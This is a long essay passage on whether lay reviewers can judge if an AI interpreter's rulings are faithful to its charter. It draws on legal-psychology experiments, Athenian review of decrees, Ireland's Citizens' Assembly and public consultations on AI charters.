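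Readers may not object when a court gives reasons that have nothing to do with law. Bonneau, Kelly and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the Effects of Multiple Opinion Rationales on Supreme Court Legitimacy*, gave 192 students a news story about a real Supreme Court decision on government surveillance. In some versions, the justices also appealed to morality or public opinion, which did not lower the students' support for the Court. In a second experiment, leaving out the legal reasons did not lower support either, even among people who thought judges shouldn't use nonlegal ones. However, Bonneau and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the Court's legitimacy was highest when it gave legal arguments, and another in which people accepted unwelcome decisions more readily if the Court was unanimous and followed precedent. Support for an institution also changes slowly, so one news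 story is a weak test.

### What the ratings can't show

These researchers asked participants whether a decision was acceptable, whether a court had been fair, or whether they trusted courts, but not what a text required. Someone could answer all of these questions according to the outcome and still read a clause correctly when asked to. The ratings are good evidence that people's sense of acceptability depends on the outcome, but much weaker evidence about whether they can judge a ruling's fidelity to the text.

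Agreeing with an outcome is also different from liking it. A reviewer with no feelings about the parties who reads the charter carefully and concludes that the interpreter got it wrong will disagree with the outcome and give the ruling a low mark, just like someone who is angry about the result. Even a panel of perfect readers would therefore produce a strong link between agreement and approval. Robinson and Evans made the link harder to interpret by asking about agreement only after people had read the opinion, which may have persuaded some of them.

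They also chose disputes that divide Americans along cultural lines, and they suggest that fair reasoning might matter more in an individual case, such as a decision on someone's benefits. Many of an AI interpreter's cases could be like this. The widow's lost benefit wouldn't threaten anyone's political identity, although reviewers might still feel sorry for her.

### Water in the desert

A better test is to change something that should make no legal difference and see whether people then read the text differently. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, did this with 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. They told everyone to imagine being a judge and decide two cases that depended on an ambiguous statute.

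In one case, a law forbids depositing "garbage, refuse, junk, or other debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants left 400 large, reusable water containers in the desert on the Mexican border, planning to return to refill them. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people crossing the border illegally. The other half read that they were construction workers who would drink the water while building a fence to stop illegal crossings.

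Kahan and colleagues also measured participants' cultural values. Hierarchical individualists accept clear ranks in society and want people to look after themselves. Egalitarian communitarians dislike such ranks and think society should look after its members. The table shows what share of the public in each group found that the defendants had broken the law.

| Who left the water | Hierarchical individualists | Egalitarian communitarians |
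|---|---|---|
| Aid workers | 77% | 52% |
| Fence builders | 41% | 74% |

Each group was more willing to call the containers junk when it disapproved of the people who had left them. Strangers may be more likely than a work crew to scatter the containers, which could make the two versions differ in law, but that difference should have moved both groups in the same direction, and they moved in opposite ones.

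The effect is large, but a minority of people voting for their side could produce it. If everyone who changed their answer did so in the expected direction, about 36% of the hierarchical individualists would have ruled differently depending on the defendants, and the other 64% the same way in both versions.

In the other case, a police officer leaked confidential information to a family-planning center, which either supported or opposed abortion. Across both cases, Kahan and colleagues estimate that a ruling's fit with people's values changed the chance of finding a violation by 22 percentage points among the public, give or take 6. The estimate was −5 points for judges, give or take 12, and 2 points for lawyers, give or take 14. For law students it was 12 points, but this was too uncertain to tell whether they resembled the lawyers or the public.

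The judges still split along cultural lines over climate change and legalizing marijuana, much as the public did. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training protects people from this bias only while they are doing legal work, because it teaches them which features of a case matter. They call this skill "situation sense", a term from Karl Llewellyn. A simpler possibility is that training made the statutes seem less ambiguous and so left less room for preference. If so, a clear explanation of the text might give lay reviewers some of the same protection.

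Professionals are also prone to some kinds of bias. In the war crimes appeal that Posner and Saran later gave to GPT-4o, federal judges responded more to the defendant's character than to precedent. Judges seem to find it easier to resist their politics than their sympathy, and the fraudster and the widow would test sympathy.

Kahan's result probably applies to AI rulings too, because the participants read no judge's ruling and their bias was in how they read the statute itself.

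### Asking people to think like a judge

*The Psychology of Legal Decision Making* (Pryor, 2016), a dissertation, offers more encouraging evidence for lay review. It tested whether people set their preferences aside when they take on a judge's role. Pryor gave the water dispute to online participants. Half imagined being judges and decided whether the defendants had broken the law. The rest read a news story and said whether people should be allowed to leave the water there. The "judges" had about a 50% chance of favoring the pro-immigrant result whatever they thought about immigration, while the others largely followed their own views. But the difference was not statistically significant in Pryor's main analysis, and Kahan's lay participants had split along cultural lines even though all of them were imagining being judges.

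Acting as a judge seems to help more when the law is clearer. Pryor described a fictional agency that funds energy research and had decided to spend all its money on wind and solar power, which most participants favored. The materials included strong arguments that the agency's officers had been appointed unconstitutionally. Some participants acted as judges and ruled on the appointments, while others acted as members of Congress and voted on whether to change the agency's membership. In both roles, choosing a change would send the money to oil and gas. Among less knowledgeable participants with average views on energy, Pryor estimates that 62% of the judges would choose the change, compared with 42% of the politicians.

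Participants who scored well on a quiz about politics and law followed their preferences even when acting as judges. Those who reached the wrong legal answer also wrote the longest justifications, as if they had to work harder to convince themselves. This pattern didn't recur in Pryor's next experiment. If it had, it would be a reason not to fill a panel with well-informed enthusiasts.

That experiment reversed which side the law favored. The president had nominated officers who would fund only oil and gas, and the arguments strongly suggested that the nominations were constitutional. Lay participants acting as judges were again more likely to follow the law. Among 74 law students, most of whom favored wind and solar, only 9% of those acting as judges ruled for wind and solar, compared with 88% of those acting as politicians.

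So people can give one answer about what the law requires and another about what they want. It is less clear that the judge's role caused the difference, because Pryor changed the role and the question together, and a politician can vote for solar power without misreading the Constitution. The correct legal answer also favored oil and gas in both experiments, so a participant who thought a good judge rules against their own wishes would have done as well as one who understood the clause.

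In a further experiment, though, an irrelevant negative image swayed participants acting as judges as much as it swayed the others. A panel's file should therefore leave out irrelevant images that could prejudice reviewers, such as a fraudster's mugshot.

### Wording the question

The wording of the question may also help. *Policy Preferences and Legal Interpretation* (2022) reports that people have difficulty separating what a statute means from what they would like it to mean. Their answers were more distinct from their preferences when they were asked how an ordinary reader would interpret the text, which is also the relevant question under the theory of ordinary meaning.

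In experiments with 300 lay people and 339 legal practitioners, Ori Katz compared instructions about how to interpret a law. Sympathy for one of the parties swayed participants less when they had to focus on the law's plain meaning than when they had to consider the legislature's intention or good policy. But the plain meaning can be a poor guide. Reviewers told to stick to the wording might reject every hearing by video call, including those that gave the resident everything an in-person hearing would have.

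Time to think could also matter. In *Moral appraisals guide intuitive legal determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues (2023) found that people's moral views of a person affected whether they thought that person had broken a rule. People departed further from the rule's literal wording under time pressure than when they had to wait before answering. Kahan and colleagues are less hopeful, because people who reason more carefully tend to be more polarized on politically charged questions such as climate change. A delay might therefore help reviewers with the widow's case but do little in a dispute about immigration.

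### How a good score can hide a useless check

Suppose reviewers ignore the charter, approving 90% of the rulings they like and 30% of those they dislike. Suppose also that 40% of rulings are faithful and liked, 40% are unfaithful and disliked, 10% are faithful but disliked, and 10% are unfaithful but liked.

| Ruling | Share of all rulings | Reviewers approve | Reviewers are right |
|---|---|---|---|
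| Faithful and liked | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Unfaithful and disliked | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Faithful but disliked | 10% | 30% | 30% |
| Unfaithful but liked | 10% | 90% | 10% |

Overall, the reviewers are right 68% of the time:

0.4 × 90% + 0.4 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 68%

Lay reviewers are right 68% of the time overall, but only because the charter usually requires what people want. When the ruling they like differs from the faithful one, they are right only 20% of the time, much worse than a coin toss. The overall figure is therefore not evidence of even a modest ability to judge fidelity.

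A larger panel makes this worse. If 11 such reviewers like the same outcomes, vote separately and decide by majority, they are right about 78% of the time overall but only about 4% of the time when the ruling they like isn't the faithful one. Adding reviewers cancels out random mistakes, which is why it worked so well for the unemotional disputes where Martínez found that lay readers converged, but it can't cancel a bias the reviewers share. A panel with mixed sympathies would do better, though mostly because its members' biases would offset one another.

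The numbers are invented, and real reviewers surely pay some attention to the text. But anyone evaluating a panel should report its results separately for rulings its members dislike.

### An experiment that would settle the question

The direct test is to vary whether a ruling is faithful independently of whether reviewers like it. Researchers would start with a few dozen short charter clauses and disputes that have a clear answer. To establish the answers, they would give the clauses and neutral facts to lawyers and to lay readers who are not among the reviewers, and keep only the disputes where large majorities of both groups agreed on the answer.

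Researchers would then write four versions of each dispute, like the four rulings about the widow and the fraudster, combining a faithful or unfaithful ruling with a winner the reviewers liked or didn't. Each reviewer would see only one version, so that nobody could spot the comparison, and would answer separately whether the charter requires the ruling and whether they could live with it. Researchers would also need to ask a different group which outcome they would prefer before anyone saw a ruling, to avoid measuring agreement after the fact.

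In the answers to the question about the charter, what would matter most is how much more often reviewers say yes to faithful rulings than to unfaithful ones, and how much more often they say yes to rulings they like than to those they dislike. These differences are 0 and 60 percentage points for the invented reviewers above, and would be 100 and 0 for reviewers who separated fidelity from liking perfectly. Real people will fall somewhere in between, and a panel could still be useful if the first difference were much larger than the second. Reliably detecting a difference of 10 points takes nearly 400 answers on each side of the comparison, which is affordable for an online study.

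The same experiment could compare ways of running a panel. Some reviewers would read the clause and answer before seeing the ruling, while others would start from the ruling. Some would imagine being judges, and others would say how an ordinary reader would understand the text. Some groups would discuss the case first, since deliberation may change how people weigh their sympathies. Lawyers should take part too, as a comparison, because a lay panel's scores of 50 and 20 would be close to lawyers' scores of 55 and 15 but far from scores of 95 and 2.

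Clauses that are open to interpretation need a different test, because nobody can write an uncontroversial answer key for them. Researchers could swap the parties, as Kahan and colleagues did, and see whether reviewers read the clause differently. If reviewers accept a video call as a hearing "in person" for the widow but not for the fraudster, they aren't applying any single reading of the charter. If they give both parties the same answer, they have been consistent but may still be wrong.

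## Athenian courts that annulled unlawful decrees

In ancient Athens, ordinary citizens judged whether public decisions followed the written laws, and their verdicts could ruin a politician. They did this through the graphe paranomon, a prosecution of someone for proposing a decree contrary to the laws. The earliest case historians can date is from 415 BCE. The suit survived until Macedon ended the democracy in 322, apart from short breaks in 411 and 404, when oligarchs seized power and abolished it.

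The Assembly, which all male citizens over 20 could attend, passed decrees by a simple majority on a show of hands. After 403 the Athenians distinguished decrees, which dealt with a particular person or situation, from laws, which were general and permanent. No decree could have more authority than a law. Athens had no single founding charter, so a decree had to agree with every law in force, including those on taxes and inheritance.

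### How a case proceeded

Any citizen could bring the suit, before or after the Assembly had voted. Giannadaki (2014), in *The Time Limit (Prothesmia) in the Graphe Paranomon*, explains that the prosecutor began with a sworn statement, which suspended the decree until the trial. He then lodged a written charge, which had to name the laws the decree contradicted and include their texts.

Each year a lottery picked 6,000 potential jurors from citizens over 30 who volunteered, and those picked swore to judge according to the laws. Further lotteries on the day of the trial decided who would sit and in which court, which made jurors hard to bribe. *Making direct democracy work* (Lyttkens, Tridimas and Lindgren, 2018) reports that a graphe paranomon needed at least 501 jurors. The trial took no more than a day. Each side spoke for a fixed time, a clerk read out the laws they cited, and no judge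 told the jurors what those laws meant. The jurors voted by secret ballot without discussing the case, and nobody could appeal.

A conviction annulled the decree. The two sides then spoke again to propose a penalty, and the known fines run from 25 drachmas to ten talents, or 60,000 drachmas, at a time when a day's work paid about two. Three convictions cost a man his political rights. The proposer was liable for only a year, but a court could annul the decree at any time. (Giannadaki defends the one-year limit against the suspicion that it applied only to laws. In one speech by Demosthenes, the time for prosecuting the author of a disastrous decree had already run out.)

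The prosecutor also took a risk. If he won less than a fifth of the votes, he was fined 1,000 drachmas, more than a year's wages for a laborer. Many historians think he also lost the right to bring this kind of suit again. Harris (2019), in *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases*, argues that the ban covered every kind of public prosecution.

### The suit against unsuitable laws

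A separate suit dealt with new laws, which the Athenians made much harder to pass. As Canevaro reconstructs the procedure in *Athenian Constitutionalism*, the Assembly first voted on whether to allow new laws. Volunteers could then propose them, and the proposals stayed on public display for a month. Next, a proposer had to persuade a court to repeal every existing law that contradicted his own, while advocates elected by the Assembly defended the old laws. A separate body of lawmakers voted only after that. Anyone could prosecute a proposer who had skipped a step or left a contradictory law in force.

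In a suit against a law, the charge was that the law was not *epitedeios*, often translated as "expedient". Canevaro argues that the word meant "fitting", and that jurors had to decide whether the new law fit with the existing laws as a whole. That is a harder test than comparing a decree with one statute. Demosthenes compared a bad law to a counterfeit coin, which makes people distrust all the others. An AI interpreter's ruling might likewise contradict no clause of its charter but fit badly with the charter as a whole. Historians know of only six suits against laws, compared with 35 cases of *graphe paranomon*, the suit against unlawful decrees, between 403 and 322 BC.

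### A gold crown for Demosthenes

In 337 the Athenians elected Demosthenes, the leading opponent of Macedon, to a board that repaired the city walls. He received ten talents of public money for the work and added some of his own. Before he had submitted his accounts, Ctesiphon proposed giving him a gold crown and announcing it in the theater of Dionysus. The proposal praised Demosthenes for his gift and for constantly speaking and acting in the people's best interests. His rival Aeschines swore his statement in 336, before the Assembly could vote, and then took six years to bring the case to trial. Harris thinks Aeschines chose 330 because Persia had just suffered a decisive defeat and he meant to accuse Demosthenes of taking Persian gold.

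Aeschines raised three objections:

- The law forbade crowning an official before he had passed an audit at the end of his term, and Demosthenes had not yet passed his.
- The law forbade proclaiming such a crown in the theater.
- The decree was false, because Demosthenes had harmed the city.

Aeschines claimed that all the laws forbade false statements in decrees. Yunis (1988), in *Law, Politics, and the Graphe Paranomon in Fourth-Century Athens*, points out that Aeschines would surely have quoted such a law if one had existed. The charge of falsehood was a political argument that he presented as a legal one.

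Only 16 of the more than 300 sections of Demosthenes' speech dealt with the law. He argued that the audit rule covered praise for a man's conduct in office, not praise for a gift, because gifts were not subject to audit. He also cited earlier decrees that had honored officials in the same way. He used nearly all the rest of the speech to defend his record, including his policy toward Macedon, and at one point told the jurors that their task was to judge what was good for the city. Aeschines won less than a fifth of the votes, could not or would not pay the fine, and went into exile.

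The verdict is a poor test of whether the jurors could find the correct legal answer, because historians who have both speeches still disagree about what it was. The jury appears to have ignored the law for the sake of a great speaker. Yunis finds more bluster than argument in Demosthenes' legal reply, and Hans Julius Wolff, who wrote the classic modern study of the suit, thought Demosthenes had no legal case at all. However, Harris notes that several surviving inscriptions record honors that fit Demosthenes' interpretation of the audit rule. If the city normally applied the rule that way, the jurors may have been right about it, although the point about gifts doesn't answer the objection about the theater. They may also have been right by accident, having voted for a man they admired.

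### Law or politics

After Macedon defeated Athens at Chaeronea in 338 BC, Hyperides got an emergency decree passed to free slaves, recall exiles and restore rights to citizens who had lost them. At his trial, the prosecutor asked whether he hadn't read the laws against this. Hyperides replied that Macedonian weapons had blocked his view of the letters. The jury acquitted him, even though he had practically admitted that the decree was illegal.

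About ten years earlier, Apollodorus had carried a decree that let the city spend its surplus on war. According to one of his allies, the Assembly's vote was unanimous. Statutes already governed where that money went, and Apollodorus had not gone through the slow process of repealing them. A jury convicted him. The jury may have been enforcing the law against a popular decree, but Yunis thinks the prosecutor must have attacked the policy as well.

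Historians have drawn different conclusions from this record, and their accounts predict different verdicts. Wolff saw the suit as a legal check that politicians abused when they argued about policy. Mogens Hansen sees these trials as primarily political and thinks that harm to the city could be enough to annul even a lawful decree. Yunis argues that the prosecutor had to show both that the decree broke a statute and that it was bad for the city or honored someone unworthy.

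| Decree | Jurors who enforce the law | Jurors who judge the policy | Jurors as Yunis describes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful and harmful | Annul | Annul | Annul |
| Unlawful but beneficial | Annul | Uphold | Uphold |
| Lawful but harmful | Uphold | Annul | Uphold |
| Lawful and beneficial | Uphold | Uphold | Uphold |

If Yunis is right, the law limited which decrees jurors could annul, but they could uphold any decree. A modern panel that worked this way would never block a faithful ruling merely because it disliked the result. But it would let through any unfaithful ruling whose result it liked, such as one upholding the cut to the fraudster's benefits.

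The evidence for this account comes mostly from speeches in which prosecutors challenge decrees granting honors. The prosecutors argue the legal case first, often by displaying the statute and the decree side by side, and then turn to politics. The speeches show what experienced speakers thought a jury wanted to hear. But because they contain both legal and political arguments, they can't show that either kind would have failed alone.

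Canevaro puts more weight on how the Athenians designed the procedure. Jurors swore to vote on the charge, the charge had to list the laws the decree allegedly broke, and speakers were supposed to keep to the point. The courts were therefore meant to enforce consistency with the laws, whether or not they succeeded. Canevaro also finds Yunis's distinction between legal and political arguments somewhat arbitrary. A speaker could draw a general principle from several old laws and show that a new measure violated it, which is still an argument about what the laws require, even if it sounds political.

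Such broad arguments seem to have been less common than narrow ones. Canevaro cites a survey by Mark Sundahl of the arguments that relied on laws read aloud in court. Most were about procedural mistakes or small contradictions with a particular law, which jurors could check by comparing two short texts.

Carawan, in *What Makes a Law "Unfitting"?*, stresses that Athens had no founding document and that suits against decrees rested on narrow legalities such as the audit rule, though speakers could build constitutional principles out of many laws. Carawan also argues, in a book, that no higher law bound the people and that litigants' appeals to the community's values decided how the laws applied. In a paper that Legal History Blog summarizes (*Lanni on Judicial Review and the Athenian 'Constitution'*, 2010), Adriaan Lanni finds that prosecutors consistently portrayed the measure they attacked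 as a threat to democratic procedure, and concludes that the suits protected the people's ways of making decisions rather than any particular values.

Lanni has also questioned whether Athens had the rule of law, since its juries enforced social norms that no statute contained. Gowder (2014), in *Democracy, Solidarity, and the Rule of Law*, replies that this defines law too narrowly, and that Athens substantially had the rule of law throughout its democratic period. That may be a fair defense of Athens, but it is less useful for a fixed charter, because if shared norms count as law, a jury can follow the law without being faithful to any text.

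### How verdicts could be predictable

Athenian courts used a new jury for every trial and had no binding precedents, so their review of decrees could easily have been chaotic. *Judicial Review by the People Themselves* (Carugati, Calvert and Weingast, 2023) uses a formal model to explain why it wasn't. It identifies two threats: verdicts might be unpredictable, and jurors might use them for partisan ends. In particular, a poor majority might vote against the rich, who might then try to overthrow the democracy. In the model, Athens needed both the incentives that the procedure created and a strong consensus on the value of constitutional democracy to avoid these threats.

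A court could annul a decree but not rewrite it, so a politician who wanted his measure to last had to propose something that both the Assembly and a large jury would tolerate. He faced a fine if he misjudged, and his rival faced one for bringing a hopeless case. Both had to guess what several hundred citizens would think, which is much easier when citizens broadly agree on the purpose of their rules.

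Large juries also made verdicts more predictable. Suppose jurors simply back one of two politicians. Lyttkens and colleagues calculate that if 51% of the year's 6,000 jurors support one of them, he will win before a random 501 jurors 68% of the time. If 40% support him, his chance is about one in 900,000. Only a fairly even split leaves much doubt. But a large jury can't cancel a bias that its members share, so a predictable verdict can still depart from the law.

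Lyttkens and colleagues think politicians used this predictability. Of the 35 known cases, 18 concerned honors or grants of citizenship, which seems an odd purpose for the city's main constitutional safeguard. They argue that most citizens cared little about who received a crown, so jurors voted on the reputations of the politicians involved. A suit over an honor then worked like an opinion poll of that year's jurors, and the winner learned that he could probably defeat his rival's more important proposals in court.

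There are reasons to doubt this ingenious theory. Honors also made up 54% of the decrees whose content is known, so there may have been many suits over honors because the Assembly passed so many of them. Lyttkens and colleagues answer that the percentages are hard to compare because the two sets of records survived in different ways. Yunis cites evidence that Athenians treated a verdict on an honor as a decision about policy, which suggests that they did care about honors. And Aeschines, an experienced politician, waited six years and still badly overestimated his support. To the extent that the theory is right, though, the verdicts on honors measured the popularity of politicians and are no evidence that jurors could judge fidelity.

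### From Athens to the AI interpreter

Athenian jurors shared a language and a memory of the laws that a modern panel would lack. Hansen estimates that half of all citizens over 30 served at least once on the Council, which prepared the Assembly's business. Athenian statutes seldom defined terms such as theft, because jurors were expected to know what they meant. The theory that ordinary readers determine a text's meaning suits such a city unusually well, and suits a charter less well if its readers have never helped to run anything under it. Even in Athens, however, women, slaves and foreigners had no political rights.

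The jurors also only had to compare a decree with a law, not find the flaw in an expert's legal opinion. But they had no lawyer to correct a speaker who misread a text. One decree made anyone who killed the mercenary commander Charidemus liable to seizure anywhere in the allies' territory. The prosecutor told the jury that the killer's captors could torture or maim him without a trial. Harris explains that the decree's key word normally meant only that they could extradite him, in this case to stand trial in Athens. A panel checking an AI interpreter could easily accept a similarly confident misreading from the AI or its critics.

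Athens could devote a full day and 501 jurors to one decree because it reviewed so few. Hansen guesses that there was about one trial a month, which would mean some 800 to 1,000 trials between 403 and 322 BC, or roughly 3% of the 30,000 decrees that the Assembly probably passed. A jury reviewed a decree only if a citizen challenged it. Review of an AI interpreter's rulings would also need challengers, and the Athenian penalty for bringing a weak case would deter a widow who lost her benefits far more than it would deter the agency that cut them off.

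The threat of a fine made Athenian proposers careful, but it would not have that effect on a machine, so any penalty would have to fall on the people who build or run it. The one-year limit on a proposer's liability would be easier to copy, since after a year the proposer could no longer be punished but the decree could still be reviewed.

Copying automatic suspension would be more dangerous. A challenge delayed Demosthenes' crown by six years, and the widow could not go that long without her income. If every challenge suspended the ruling at issue, the agency could withhold her benefits by challenging the ruling that restored them. A safer rule would let a challenge suspend only rulings that take something away from a resident, and would set a deadline for the panel's decision.

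## Citizens' assemblies and proposals for constitutional juries

Athenian jurors heard the speeches and voted the same day, without discussing the case. Members of a modern citizens' assembly may spend several weekends on one question, with expert briefings and long discussions in small groups. If lay people misjudge a charter mainly because they lack time and information, an assembly should do much better.

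### Ireland and the Eighth Amendment

In 1983 Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment to their constitution, which recognized "the right to life of the unborn" as equal to the mother's. In 2016 the government asked a Citizens' Assembly of 99 members, chaired by the Supreme Court judge Mary Laffoy, whether to change the amendment.

*‘Systematizing’ constitutional deliberation* (Farrell, Suiter and Harris, 2018) describes how the assembly worked. A market research company recruited members door to door, aiming to match the population by sex, age, social class and region. Members sat at tables of seven or eight, each with a trained facilitator who gave everyone a chance to speak, and changed tables after each weekend.

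The assembly spent nine and a half days over five weekends on abortion. Members read briefing papers in advance, questioned legal, medical and ethical experts, and heard from campaign groups and from women who gave personal accounts. In surveys after each weekend, most members said that they had ample opportunity to speak and that others respected their views. Retaining members, who were unpaid, was harder, and the organizers had to recruit 152 people over 15 months to fill the 99 seats.

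The Irish Times' *Assembly votes to mandate Oireachtas to legislate for abortion* reports the first three ballots, in April 2017. Members voted 79–12 against keeping the amendment in full and 50–39 for replacing or amending it instead of simply repealing it. They then voted 51–38 for a provision explicitly authorizing the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, to legislate on abortion, rather than for writing the rules into the constitution itself.

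The assembly also recommended allowing abortion for any reason up to 12 weeks. Politicians then made the final proposals considerably more conservative, according to de Londras's *The Irish Referendum on Abortion* (2018). In May 2018, 66% of voters approved the constitutional change (Carnegie UK, *Citizens’ Assembly of Ireland*, 2026).

It is hard to tell how much the assembly contributed. *The death of conservative Ireland?* (Elkink, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) found that voters who knew about the assembly were more likely to support the change, but those voters may have been more liberal to begin with. A month before the assembly voted, only 16% of the public wanted to keep the amendment as it was. In the assembly, 13% of members did, so on the basic question they agreed with people who had not deliberated.

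### What the clause should say and what it says

Members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly were deciding what the constitution should say, so disliking its existing text was a good reason to vote for change. For someone checking a ruling's fidelity to that text, the same dislike would be a source of error. In 1992, the Irish Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment allowed an abortion for a suicidal 14-year-old girl. The assembly voted on whether the law should permit abortion when a woman is at risk of suicide, but nobody asked it whether the court had read the clause correctly. The assembly's success shows that lay people can work through a difficult subject, including some of the law, but it is only indirect evidence that they can judge a ruling's fidelity.

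Members did face one question of interpretation, which was what the constitution would require if voters simply deleted the amendment. Carolan (2017), in *Considering the First Phase of Ireland’s Citizen Assembly*, explains that some judges before 1983 had thought the constitution already protected the unborn. Nobody could be sure what the old position was or whether deletion would restore it. Laffoy advised members that repeal might leave the law uncertain, and some said they had voted for replacement for that reason. One said the advice had persuaded her but she wasn't sure it was correct.

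Carolan takes the vote as a sign that members paid close attention to legal detail. They may also have deferred to a judge, as German lay assessors tend to do. The advice seems to have been sound, since Carolan also thought repeal could lead to long litigation. But the member who doubted the advice had no obvious way to check it.

The organizers also influenced the result through the order of the ballots. Members had to choose between repeal and replacement before they knew whether the replacement would free parliament to legislate or restrict its power to do so. The vote caused confusion and some heated exchanges, but Laffoy refused to rerun it. Carolan warns more generally that experts and organizers can steer an assembly through the agenda, the sequence of questions and the briefing material. The Irish organizers tried to make the material legally accurate, though this arguably made the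 discussions more legalistic.

A legalistic discussion might suit a panel that has to judge fidelity. But a briefing that explains a disputed clause usually has to adopt one reading of it, and members may never learn that there was another. In the dispute over hearings by video call, a briefing that defined "in person" as "face to face, including on screen" would have decided the case.

### Recommendations that went nowhere

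The abortion vote was unusual in leading to a change. Doyle and Walsh (2020), in *Deliberation in Constitutional Amendment*, count 28 recommendations for constitutional amendments from the assembly and its predecessor, the Constitutional Convention, a third of whose members were politicians. By 2020, only three had led to amendments, on abortion, same-sex marriage and blasphemy. Doyle and Walsh, who both advised the assembly, think recommendations succeeded when the public was already somewhat interested in change and the parliamentary majority did not deeply object.

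The Convention came close to challenging a court's interpretation when it considered economic and social rights. In 2001 the Supreme Court had held that judges could not order the government to fulfil such rights, even if the constitution expressly protected them. 85% of Convention members voted to strengthen these rights, and 59% wanted courts to be able to consider whether the state was gradually fulfilling them. Members rejected the result of the court's reading, but they proposed to change the text and did not say that the court had misread it. The government objected to the cost and to giving judges power over spending, and the proposal stalled.

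Voters can also reject what an assembly recommends. In 2015, 73% of Irish voters opposed the Convention's proposal to lower the minimum age for presidential candidates from 35 to 21. In Canada, British Columbia's assembly of 160 citizens recommended a new voting system almost unanimously in 2004. Nearly 58% of voters supported it in a referendum the next year, just short of the required 60%, and only 39% supported it in a second referendum in 2009. A panel's considered view of what is acceptable can be quite different from the public's, even when its members are chosen by lottery and resemble the population.

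### How deliberation changes opinions

Much of the evidence on deliberation comes from deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Researchers survey a random sample of the public, invite them to a weekend of briefings and moderated discussion, and then survey them again. *Deliberative democracy and the countermajoritarian problem* (Ghosh, 2006) reviews the early results. The first poll, held in Britain in 1994, gathered about 300 people to discuss crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to prevent crime fell from 57% to 38%. Participants also answered significantly more questions about the legal system correctly.

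The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warns that discussion can also cause group polarization, in which members with minority views keep quiet or give way and the majority becomes more extreme. Fishkin has found no systematic polarization in deliberative polls. Sunstein suggests this is because participants receive balanced material, have moderators and answer a questionnaire instead of voting as a group. In a larger American experiment in 2019, more than 500 voters deliberated for a long weekend. Compared with a control group, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on policy and became less hostile to each other.

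Better knowledge would clearly help someone check a ruling, but changes of opinion are harder to evaluate because there is no answer key for questions such as how many people a country should imprison. In a 2001 Australian poll on reconciliation with Indigenous people, support for some positions sympathetic to them rose by more than 20 percentage points, and opinion shifted further in small groups that had Indigenous members. Ghosh sees this as a sign that people learn about one another's interests. But a review panel that met the widow might become more sympathetic to her without understanding the charter any better. The polls can't settle this because participants were never asked whether a ruling followed from a text.

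### Proposals for constitutional juries

Some theorists would let citizens chosen by lottery decide constitutional questions. In *Judicial Review, Constitutional Juries and Civic Constitutional Fora*, Zurn (2011) compares plans by Ghosh and Horacio Spector with his own, in which citizens would amend the constitution instead. *Rights, Mini-Publics, and Judicial Review* (2022) proposes letting citizens choose between competing interpretations.

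| Proposal | Who sits | Question | Force of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosh's Citizens' Court | About 200 citizens who have passed a test on the briefing material | Does a law or official action violate a bill of rights? | A 60% majority can strike it down, and parliament can reverse the decision, perhaps also by 60% |
| Spector's constitutional jury | 36 to 72 citizens | Does a law violate an individual's constitutional rights? | The jury can nullify the law but sets no binding precedent |
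| Zurn's civic fora | A series of citizens' panels, then all voters | Should the constitution change? | A ratified amendment binds the courts |
| *Rights, Mini-Publics, and Judicial Review* | A representative panel of citizens | Which reasonable interpretation of a right should become law? | The majority's choice can replace the court's |

Ghosh, who developed the plan further in *Deliberative Democracy and the Countermajoritarian Difficulty* (2010), argues that once the facts are settled, most constitutional cases are trade-offs between moral values. A judge's analytical skill may then be no great advantage, while a diverse jury would consider more points of view. He wants the bill of rights to include a catch-all for substantial injustice, so that its wording doesn't tightly constrain the jury. His court is a poor model for checking fidelity because he designed it largely to let citizens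 decide what is acceptable. Zurn mainly worries that it would protect rights too weakly. Its juries would avoid finely balanced cases, and a large enough majority in parliament could shield a law from review in advance, even a law that kept members of that majority in office.

Spector would let people who bring a rights case choose a jury instead of the ordinary courts. He argues that jurors would recognize burdens that the judicial elite is unlikely to suffer. The jury would have to give reasons, but earlier decisions would not bind it. Zurn objects that sympathetic people would probably get much more protection than unsympathetic ones. Small juries would also disagree by chance. If 55% of citizens would find a violation after deliberating, two separate juries of 36 deciding by simple majority would reach opposite verdicts about 44% of the time, compared with about 16% for juries of 200.

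Zurn would leave individual cases to a specialized constitutional court. He argues that any court applying a vague clause ends up adding to it, which only the people as a whole have the authority to do. His citizens' panels would therefore select proposed amendments and put them to a referendum. If an AI interpreter ruled that a video call counts as a hearing "in person", citizens could change the clause to say otherwise without having to show that the ruling was wrong. But the change would come too late for a resident who had already lost a benefit under the ruling, and the AI would also interpret the amendment. Zurn concedes that a court might ignore or distort an amendment, though it would have no right to.

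*Rights, Mini-Publics, and Judicial Review* proposes involving citizens only when the Supreme Court and the public are both divided over a right. Judges would supply a list of reasonable interpretations, and citizens would discuss them, suggest others and vote. If the court had split 5–4 and the citizens preferred the losing side's interpretation, that interpretation would become law. The argument is that when well-informed, impartial people still disagree about a right, no neutral test can show who is correct, so the decision should come from a procedure that gives their views equal weight.

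This division of labor is sensible because lawyers would judge which interpretations are faithful enough to offer, and citizens would choose the one they find most just. However, a misreading that all the judges shared would never reach the citizens. A single AI interpreter produces no dissents, so its operators would need another trigger. They could put the same question to several models and call a panel when the answers differ, as ChatGPT's and Claude's did on whether the Third Amendment keeps a governor out of a private house.

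### Public input into AI charters

AI companies have begun to consult the public, mainly about what their charters should say. In 2023, in a project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them online. The resulting list overlapped by about half with Anthropic's own. Anthropic trained a model on the public's list and found that it showed less social bias than one trained on the company's list and was about as capable. The participants did not deliberate as an assembly would, and Anthropic's researchers, not the participants, evaluated the finished model.

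OpenAI's collective alignment project came closer to a check on rulings. In 2025 the company asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult prompts by preference. It then had a model rank the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec, and it revised parts of the Model Spec where the two rankings differed. OpenAI could also have tested participants' judgment of fidelity to the text by showing them the relevant passage and asking which answer it required.

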